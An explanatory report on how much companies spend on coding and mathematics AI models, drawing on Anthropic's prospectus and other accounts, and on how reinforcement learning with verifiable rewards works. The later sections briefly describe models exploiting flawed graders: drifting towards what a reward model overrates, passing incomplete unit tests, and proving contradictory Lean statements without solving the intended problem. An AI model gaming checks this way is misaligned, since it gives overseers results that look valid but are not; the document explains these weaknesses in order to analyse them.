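# Corporate investment in coding and mathematics AI models, and what it implies about the pace of progress

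## What is a company paying for when it invests in a coding or mathematics model?

A coding or mathematics model is an AI model trained especially to write software or solve mathematical problems. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They sell coding models mainly to programmers and their employers, and several expect models with these skills to carry out AI research later. Whether their spending is evidence about the pace of progress depends on what the money buys, and people use "investment" to mean several different things.

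Most coding models are general models with extra training on code, and can also draft a letter or summarise a contract. A specialised prover is much narrower. It writes formal proofs in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. With Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, people translate a problem into Lean, AlphaProof searches for a proof, and Lean's checker accepts it only if every step is valid. Provers have few buyers outside mathematics and the checking of critical software, while general models with good coding skills have buyers in almost every field. This wide use makes it hard to work out how much of a general model's cost to assign to code.

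The turn to code began in 2021, when OpenAI made Codex by training a language model from its GPT-3 family further on public code. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, built Codex into Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. In 2022, Google made Minerva for mathematics by training a general model further on scientific papers and web pages full of formulas. The extra training was still imitation, because both models learned to continue text that people had written.

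OpenAI changed the method with o1, which it previewed in September 2024. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes o1 as the general model GPT-4o with further training by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For o1, the tasks were mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program could check. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, say the current wave of RL spending began with o1.

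### Where a dollar goes

Much of what a developer spends on its next model pays for chips and the data centres that house and power them, though often through rent. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024, so its cloud bill covered practically all the computing it used. The cloud company had bought the chips and recorded the purchase in its own accounts, so adding its building costs to OpenAI's rent would count the same chips twice. Treating all of those building costs as spending on leading models would also be a mistake, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other uses.

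Once the developer has computing power, it pretrains the model. The model predicts each next fragment in a vast store of text, including code, and when a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The model learns grammar, history and Python in the same run, so there is no reliable way to tell how much of the cost went to Python.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at each task, sometimes hundreds, and an automatic grader scores them. Patel and AJ point out that RL therefore requires a lot of inference, the same kind of computation a model performs when it answers a customer. The score is called a verifiable reward when the grader runs a test suite, compares the attempt with a known answer or uses a proof checker.

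Part of the investment pays for people to build the tasks and graders. A typical coding task consists of a snapshot of a software project with some failing tests, an instruction to fix the fault, and a script that reruns the tests. Developers call the set of tasks, tools and graders an RL environment. Mathematics tasks are cheaper to supply because a question with a known answer often needs no tools. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training, so a badly made task can waste more money than its purchase price.

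Part of the money also goes to wages for researchers and engineers, and to outside specialists. Patel and AJ mention people with science doctorates who write hard questions and the marking schemes for them. One founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty is mainly in managing such experts and checking their work, rather than in finding them.

A company pays for experiments as well as for the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Before that run, it tries ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with all spending on research compute, the computing power that a company uses for training, experiments and internal work. It puts the final runs at 9.6% of that spending for OpenAI in 2024, and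 at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but the companies differ enormously in size, and each spent most of the money on something other than the released models.

The rest of each dollar goes to serving customers. The best evidence on this share comes from Anthropic alone, because it has filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27 cents of each dollar that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least 66 cents went to training, research and the company's own use of its model, Claude. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how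 it divides them, so the split between research and service depends partly on the company's own accounting.

Across these stages, only the coding and mathematics tasks, their graders and the RL compute used on them are clearly specific to those two subjects. The rest of the money pays for a general model or for the knowledge of how to make one.

### One year, four figures

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Accountants spread it over the life of the asset instead of charging it against a single year's income. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity in future years, and the buyer often has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Revenue is what a company earned from customers in a stated period. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the company may never have earned that amount in an actual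 year. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary for investors, some companies calculate run rate from recent bookings instead of revenue.

These terms can refer to very different amounts, as the example of an invented company, Larch, shows. In one year Larch rents $250 million of computing power. It uses $80 million of that to serve customers and $170 million for research, including $20 million for the final training run of its new model. It also pays $400 million for chips and a building that will open the following January. In December it signs a contract to rent $3 billion of capacity over the next five years.

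| What a newspaper might call Larch's "investment" | Sum | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $20 million | Experiments, wages, tasks, failed models |
| Research compute | $170 million | Wages, tasks, and the chips Larch bought |
| Capital expenditure | $400 million | All rent and all wages |
| Compute commitment | $3 billion | Everything Larch paid this year |

All four figures are correct, though the largest is 150 times the smallest. The $170 million includes the $20 million, and the $3 billion will appear again over five years as spending on research compute and the cost of serving customers. Adding this year's commitment to next year's spending therefore counts part of it twice.

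Suppose Larch spent $5 million of the final run on RL with code and mathematics, and $10 million on buying the tasks. The spending traceable to the two subjects is then $15 million, plus an unknown share of the experiments. None of the four figures in the table is close to a measure of that spending.

Larch's income can also be reported in two ways. It earned $120 million over the year, but its run rate is $240 million, which is its December income of $20 million multiplied by twelve. Both figures are correct, and a fast-growing company will prefer to quote the higher one.

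Real accounts show the same spread. Based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the commitments in Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 were about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of that year. That total includes purchase contracts and leases, but National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that Anthropic left out deals without a fixed sum. Some of the contracts are also more binding than others. Tom's Hardware lists some under which Anthropic owes a minimum regardless of use, and a very large one with SpaceXAI that either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

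A reported loss is also a poor measure of spending. About nine tenths of Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes rose in value because the company did, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss even though the company paid out no cash.

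### Measuring what the money buys

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a model's result is usually the percentage it gets right. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of real bugs from software projects, with tests that pass once a model has fixed them. Percentages do not translate directly into ability, because a step from 60% to 70% may be harder or easier than one from 20% to 30%. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show which is better, and researchers call the benchmark saturated. In code and mathematics, a benchmark with an automatic grader also has the same parts as an RL environment, so developers can train on very similar tasks. METR (2026), a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, concedes that this makes it hard to write gradable tasks whose results do not overstate how well models perform in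 real work.

METR's own measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, mostly software jobs, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

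$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the value of $t$ at which the formula gives one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works on its own; a model usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't succeed half the time on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

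The estimates are rough. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. It came to consider any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

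The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, 41 in the version Epoch AI describes, into a single score for each model. It uses a method from school testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Epoch works out which benchmarks are harder from models that have taken several of the same ones, and can then place even models with no benchmark in common on one scale. It estimates each model's capability $C_m$ and each benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ together. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap $C_m - D_b$ and on how steep the curve is for that benchmark. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. These values are a matter of choice and the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so the scores don't mean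 that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Spending, speed and cause

People who cite AI investment as a sign of fast progress usually combine the claims that the spending is large, that capability is rising fast, and that the spending causes the rise. Company accounts can establish the size of the spending, at least for companies that publish them. The rise in capability has to be measured separately, using benchmarks, horizons and the ECI, which have the weaknesses just described. The causal claim needs separate evidence too, because two quantities that both climb steeply will look related whether or not they are.

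Spending on computing power clearly contributes to progress, since nobody can run pretraining or RL without it, but how much extra capability an extra dollar buys is much less clear. Better models also lead to more spending, because they attract customers whose payments, and the prospect of future revenue, finance more chips. A new method can raise capability and make further spending attractive at the same time, as o1 arguably did. A developer behind the leaders may also be able to learn from them which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in their figures but leave the question open, because MiniMax's high share for final runs fits the idea and Z.ai's lower share does not.

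Whether a better model appears to cost more can depend on which spending is counted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing power for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor. Comparing only final training runs would suggest that OpenAI spent less to get a better model. However, Epoch thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more computing power to develop once experiments are included, which would suggest that OpenAI spent more to get the better model.

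## How much is being spent?

No large AI developer appears to publish a separate figure for its spending on code or mathematics. Anthropic has disclosed the most because it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The main costs that Tom's Hardware describes in Anthropic's accounts are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, and spending on code and mathematics is spread across them. Any estimate therefore has to start from much larger totals.

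### Capital expenditure

Big technology companies' spending on data centres and chips is the largest total. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital expenditure for the year at nearly $700 billion. The companies have since raised their plans. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish article citing Reuters, puts the 2026 total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than 7,300 billion kronor, or roughly $720 billion at the exchange rate implied by the article's figure for Anthropic's commitments. At the same rate, Amazon expects to spend about $218 billion, Alphabet $197 billion, Microsoft $169 billion and Meta $138 billion.

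Spending also sped up during the year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) adds Oracle to these four and finds that the five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months, their capital expenditure equalled 2.3% of US economic output, compared with 1.33% in 2025. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027.

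It is hard to tell from these sums how much is spent on coding models in particular. Axios notes that some of the money goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the hardware also has other uses, and outsiders can't see how it is divided among them. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had computing power equal to between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, in late 2025. The range is wide because Epoch doesn't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud rentals and other AI products. Meta's spending is hard to break down for the same reason.

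### Anthropic's computing bill

The most reliable figures for a single developer come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on 26 October 2026 and amended a week later. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter alone it spent $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), which cites the amended filing.

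Anthropic's compute spending has grown just as steeply over a longer period. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts it at $433 million in 2023. Spending in 2025 was $7.33 billion, which *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives as three times the 2024 figure. If Anthropic spent only as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its 2026 total would be close to $29 billion, about four times the 2025 total.

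Part of the latest jump came from higher prices. Anthropic entered the third quarter with less capacity than its customers wanted and bought $5 billion of computing power through short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2026) says in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that the price of chips rented at short notice had risen at least 40% since February. He adds that Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice that price for a large block of Nvidia chips. A fourfold rise in spending therefore means a smaller rise in the computing power available to train models.

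Tom's Hardware estimates the research share by starting with the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and subtracting $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, nearly five times the roughly $1.2 billion that the same calculation gives for the first half of 2025. According to Dagens PS, the Financial Times puts the share of capacity that serves paying customers at about 25%, which is consistent with this estimate.

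Part of the $5.93 billion, though, pays for Anthropic's engineers and office staff to use Claude, rather than for training runs and experiments. That use costs money whether or not it leads to a better model. The company says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, Financial Express reports.

Anthropic's accounts also provide a rare check on estimates based on leaks, which supply most of the figures for its rivals. Epoch AI had broken down Anthropic's 2025 spending using projections that The Information, a technology news site, reported late that year. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* charts this breakdown, with $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for computing for customers. The combined $6.8 billion is about 7% below the $7.33 billion that Anthropic later recorded for computing. The estimate of total spending was less accurate, at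 $9.7 billion against recorded operating expenses of $12.65 billion, and most of the shortfall was outside computing.

### Why the tallies of Anthropic's commitments disagree

Anthropic's contracts for future years are much larger than anything it has spent so far. It left the total blank in the October filing, so journalists and bloggers added up the contracts themselves. Their totals ranged from about $450 billion to $807 billion, mostly because they counted different contracts.

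The low figure comes from the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it covers cloud-computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Anthropic has also agreed to lease equipment from the chip company Broadcom for about $161 billion. Reuters included those leases in its total of at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. According to Dina, Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of that sum or must pay it regardless of how much it uses.

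In his newsletter *AI*, Michael Parekh (2026) reports a total of $750 billion, which includes the Broadcom leases and up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. Those two items account for nearly all the difference between his total and the Journal's $450 billion. Tom's Hardware gives a slightly higher total of $782 billion to $807 billion. It adds estimates for Google chips due from 2028, a deal with the chipmaker AMD that has no fixed price, and the maximum Anthropic could pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that MarketWatch's $807 billion estimate also mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

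The contracts also changed while people were adding them up. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Puts SpaceX In Spotlight* reports that Anthropic signed and amended its SpaceXAI deals between May and October. The table below shows how the amounts changed for the five largest suppliers that Reuters named in September. The last column draws on the Asianet Newsable article and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

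| Supplier | Confidential draft, reported in September | October filing | After the November amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | About $161 billion |
| Google | $111.1 billion | At least $114.5 billion | About $121 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | At least $110 billion | About $110 billion |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
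| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion | At least $47.2 billion |

The five together grew by about $61 billion between the draft and the amendment.

On 2 November Anthropic gave its own total, $895.4 billion, which is higher than every outside tally. That figure excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on more Google chips and the $20 billion or more for AMD, which together would take the sum past $1 trillion. The five suppliers in the table, plus the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, account for about $646 billion of Anthropic's total, leaving roughly $250 billion in contracts that the press lists did not itemise. Some of these contracts presumably run for a very long time, because Anthropic expects to make payments as late as 2045.

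The total is spread over almost two decades, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic will spend next year. According to The Tribune, the company expects to incur $447.5 billion, about half of the total, before December 2030. Hindustan Times reports that about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. This is the most useful of these figures because it can be compared with current spending. Anthropic's third-quarter bill works out at about $40 billion a year, so its existing contracts already imply a rise of around 75%. After those 12 months, the contracts average about $115 billion a year until the end of 2030.

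Anthropic could owe $120.5 billion under the SpaceXAI deal if it stays into 2029, but it is committed to much less. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which is due in December 2026. The minimum terms end in January and March 2027, after which Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay for at most about seven months at full capacity, or about $22 billion.

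### The delay between buying and using compute

Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, because suppliers need time to order chips and build or extend data centres. A new site may need a grid connection and extra power generation before it can open. Suppliers also have to raise money. Dina reports that Broadcom has sought $60 billion in debt to pay for its chips, and a company borrowing that much has good reason to want a customer who can't cancel.

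Anthropic records the expense only as the capacity becomes available. Apart from the short-term purchases, most of the computing power it used in the third quarter of 2026 therefore reflects decisions it made between January and September 2025. By the same reasoning, the contracts it signed in the autumn of 2026 will mostly affect its costs in late 2027 and 2028. A developer's new contracts therefore reflect its managers' current expectations, whereas its current bill reflects what they expected more than a year ago.

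Companies investing in AI expect revenue as well as capability, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats these as separate questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026) reports him saying on a podcast that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners could exist within a few years, but he was much less sure how soon they would earn money. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power starting at the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Expecting growth a year too early would be enough to cause this. So a company can expect very fast progress and still buy less computing power than that expectation alone would justify.

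Buying too little computing capacity also hurts a company, as Anthropic found in the third quarter. The quickest way to get more is to rent a data centre that someone else has already built. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use more than 220,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. On the same day, it doubled some usage limits for its programming tool, Claude Code. SpaceX had built up its computing capacity partly to train its own model, Grok, and could rent capacity to a rival at a high price.

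Anthropic is also changing how it buys computing power. Under a scheme called Anthropic Direct, it obtains chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and installs them in rented data centres, as Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) explains. Some of its spending will then shift from cloud bills to its own equipment. Its cloud bills alone would show slower growth even if the company were using more computing power.

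### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so its spending figures come from its announcements and leaks. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, more than twice what Anthropic spent. The gap has since narrowed, which fits You's finding that compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

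OpenAI's long-term plans are larger and vaguer. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (October 2025) listed a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, an agreement with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity (measured by electricity drawn) and another with AMD for six gigawatts. The Oracle deal alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, so most of the payments must come later. The Decoder counts more than 30 gigawatts across the deals OpenAI announced in 2025, but adds that much about them remains unclear.

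In September 2026, Parekh put OpenAI's compute plans at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion, the latter figure coming from The Information. Two months later, Anthropic's own total was over 70% higher than $517 billion. The OpenAI figure could be wrong by as much, in either direction, and nobody can check it until the company files a prospectus.

The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to research is even harder to estimate. Dwarkesh cites an Epoch AI estimate that roughly a quarter of its 2024 compute spending went to inference, which would leave about three quarters for research. He thinks the share for inference is now about half, if not higher. On those two assumptions, research would take between $25 billion and $37.5 billion of the $50 billion for 2026. The lower figure depends on Dwarkesh's guess, from a blog post he gave himself two hours to write. Anthropic's figures also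 give some reason to doubt it, since the share of its compute that served paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. But OpenAI's business is different, so it may not have followed the same trend.

Even this rough calculation cannot be done from public figures for Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, because each uses its chips for other things or rents them out. Epoch AI, which ranked AI developers for late 2025, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, in the middle of Epoch's range for Google DeepMind. It also estimates that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, that Meta's AI laboratory was unlikely to have been the leader, and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

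Chinese developers that publish accounts spend far less. Voronoi's chart gives $140 million of research compute for MiniMax and $180 million for Z.ai, so Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much as either. Both Chinese companies put a larger share of their computing budget into research than Anthropic did, and Z.ai put in almost all of it. Spending at DeepSeek and Alibaba can't be inferred from these two companies. Both are better known for their models, and neither reports how much of its computing budget goes to research.

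### Tasks and graders

RL environments are the clearest example of spending on particular skills, and most of that market is private. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but the investment firm Wing estimates that actual purchases are far lower.

At the prices Barber and Denain collected, $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion, based on Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 of computing power per task. The top of that range is about what Anthropic would spend in a year on computing power for all its research and internal use, at its rate in the first half of 2026. So if Anthropic did spend $1 billion on tasks, it must have bought mostly expensive ones or left many of the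 cheap ones unused. A budget of $1 billion is possible on these numbers, but it would have made RL one of the company's largest uses of computing power.

Developers also buy environments that imitate websites and office software, to train models in clerical work. Even a confirmed total for environment purchases would therefore overstate spending on code and mathematics.

### Mathematics start-ups

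A few small companies work almost entirely on mathematics, so there is no need to estimate what share of their spending to count. Harmonic, whose model Aristotle writes formal proofs in Lean, raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Axiom, which also builds models for formal proof, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion.

The two companies raised $320 million to spend, possibly over several years. Their valuations are higher, but those only reflect what investors thought each company was worth. Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have used up both companies' funding in about three days. If large sums are going into mathematics, they are in the general developers' research budgets, where outsiders can't see them.

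### An illustration of the coding and mathematics share

Anthropic's research spending puts rough limits on how much one developer could be spending on coding and mathematics models. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's accounts that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The percentages applied to that sum below are invented for illustration.

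Let $R$ be that sum, $r$ the share of it that goes to RL, and $v$ the part of RL that uses coding and mathematics tasks. Let $p$ be the share of $R$ that goes to pretraining, and $c$ the part of pretraining that counts towards the two subjects. Experiments belong with whichever kind of training they support. The spending $S$ is then:

$$S = R \times (r v + p c)$$

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
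|---|---|---|
| RL as a share of research and internal use ($r$) | 15% | 50% |
| Code and mathematics as a share of RL ($v$) | 40% | 80% |
| Pretraining as a share of research and internal use ($p$) | 60% | 40% |
| Share of pretraining counted ($c$) | None | 25% |
| Result as a share of research and internal use | 6% | 50% |
| Result in dollars | $0.36 billion | $2.97 billion |

The high case is about eight times the low one, partly because they count different things. The low case excludes pretraining because Anthropic would have pretrained a general model anyway, so it approximates what the company would save if it stopped giving code and mathematics special attention. The high case also includes a quarter of pretraining, for the code and formulas in the training text, so it comes closer to covering all spending that helps Claude program or calculate.

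The estimate depends most on the share of research compute that goes to RL. Raising that share from 15% to 50%, with the other low assumptions unchanged, increases the estimate from $0.36 billion to $1.19 billion. Doubling the share of RL that uses code and mathematics increases it only to $0.71 billion. A developer that wanted outsiders to understand its investment in these subjects could help most by publishing how much of its research compute goes to RL.

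These estimates exclude purchased tasks. If Anthropic had actually spent $1 billion a year on environments, all for code and mathematics, six months of purchases would add $0.5 billion. That would more than double the low estimate and raise the high one by about a sixth, to roughly $3.5 billion. The higher total is still less than 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in an average six months of 2026.

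## Why do developers train on code and mathematics first?

A computer can check most programs and many mathematical answers without a person's help. Once a developer has paid for a task and its grader, a model can attempt the task hundreds of times, and scoring each extra attempt costs little beyond the computing power. It is harder to train a model this way to write letters, because someone has to decide which of two letters is better.

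Developers were already asking people to compare pairs of answers and training a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model could score millions of answers, but its scores were only predictions, and training pushed the main model towards whatever the reward model overrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes avoiding this error as the key advantage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed program grades the answers. The guide also lists formal logic, factual questions that a database can answer, and games as subjects that a program can grade. Games are at least as easy to check as code, but many companies pay for programming and few would pay for a better chess player.

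### How a model learns from eight attempts

Many published training recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or something close to it. DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of attempts at each task, which differ because it chooses each fragment of text partly at random. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training software converts the reward $r_i$ of each attempt into a score $A_i$ that compares it with the rest of the group of $G$ attempts, using the formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

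$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each passing attempt therefore scores $(1 - 0.25)/0.43$, about +1.73, and each failing attempt scores $(0 - 0.25)/0.43$, about −0.58. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of the two passing attempts more likely and that of the six failures less likely. It usually also limits how much a single update can change the model.

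The scores depend on how rare success is. If only one attempt in eight passes, it scores about +2.65, but if four pass, each scores +1, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

Older methods compared each attempt with a forecast from a separate "critic" model, which was typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it needs no critic. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every part of an attempt gets the same score. Training therefore reinforces pointless steps in an attempt that passes and discourages sound steps in one that fails at the end. GRPO relies on many attempts at many tasks to average out these mistakes.

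This way of learning saves human labour but uses a lot of computing power. A pass or failure gives the model at most one bit of information, and less when one outcome is more likely than the other. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that an attempt at a task near the limit of a leading model's ability can run to more than a million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), so the model would learn less than one bit per million tokens. The article estimates that RL of this kind yields roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing power as pretraining, in which the model learns from every token of the training text. One bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about which word comes next, so the ratio doesn't mean that RL is a million times less useful.

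### Why developers keep buying harder tasks

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, which is 0 or 1 respectively. The top of the fraction is then zero, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, although the developer has paid for eight attempts.

The chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one pass and one failure is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of passing on each attempt. If that chance is 2%, only about 15% of groups of eight contain any success, compared with about 73% of groups of 64. This explains the rule of thumb several people gave Barber and Denain that a task should have a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Hard tasks use so much computing power because they require many attempts. A task the model has not yet passed may also be impossible,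 so a developer may pay a second person to solve it without seeing the answer.

Tasks also stop being useful when they become too easy. When a model passes a task 90% of the time, about 43% of its groups of eight attempts contain no failures. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that their model's eventual performance improved when they permanently removed every problem it had passed at least 90% of the time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard tasks sooner, at a pass rate of around 70%. As training succeeds, more tasks become too easy, so a set that suited last year's model may teach this year's almost nothing.

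A developer can save very hard tasks for later. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a scheme that collects more worked solutions for the model to imitate when it can't yet solve a problem, and uses that problem in RL only once the model sometimes succeeds.

Another option is to make more attempts at each problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using three small open models and about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. It defined the computing budget as the number of problems per batch, times the attempts per problem, times the number of updates. The best number of attempts grew with the budget and then levelled off, and in one set of runs 2,048 attempts per problem did no better than 512. On easy problems the extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable, and on hard ones they helped it find rare solutions. Cheng and colleagues expected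 the levelling off, because the model and the set of problems stayed the same. At that point a developer needs new problems or a better starting model to make good use of more computing power.

### What the checkers miss

| Checker | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The final answer matches a stored one | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer; a right answer in an unexpected form |
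| Unit tests | The program behaves correctly in the prepared cases | Faults in other cases; code that is slow, insecure or hard to maintain |
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Every step follows from the formal statement | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem |

Answers are easiest to check when the correct one is already known, but a simple text comparison would reject "0.5" if the stored answer is "1/2". Algebra software can handle many such cases. For answers that can take many forms, *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an answer means the same as the stored one, which brings back some of the uncertainty of a reward model.

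Formatting can greatly affect results. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), an untrained model scored 13% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, largely because its answers weren't in the format the grader required. Training on examples raised the score to 55%, and part of that gain came from learning the format.

Unit tests check more of the work, because the program has to run. A bug-fixing task usually includes tests that passed before the repair and must still pass, so the model doesn't break something else. But the tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass even if some are better designed, and that difference matters to programmers who have to maintain the code.

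Lean gives the strongest guarantee, but it doesn't check whether someone translated the problem into Lean correctly. If the translated statement contains contradictory assumptions, a model can prove it in a few lines without solving the original problem, and Lean will accept the proof because it is valid.

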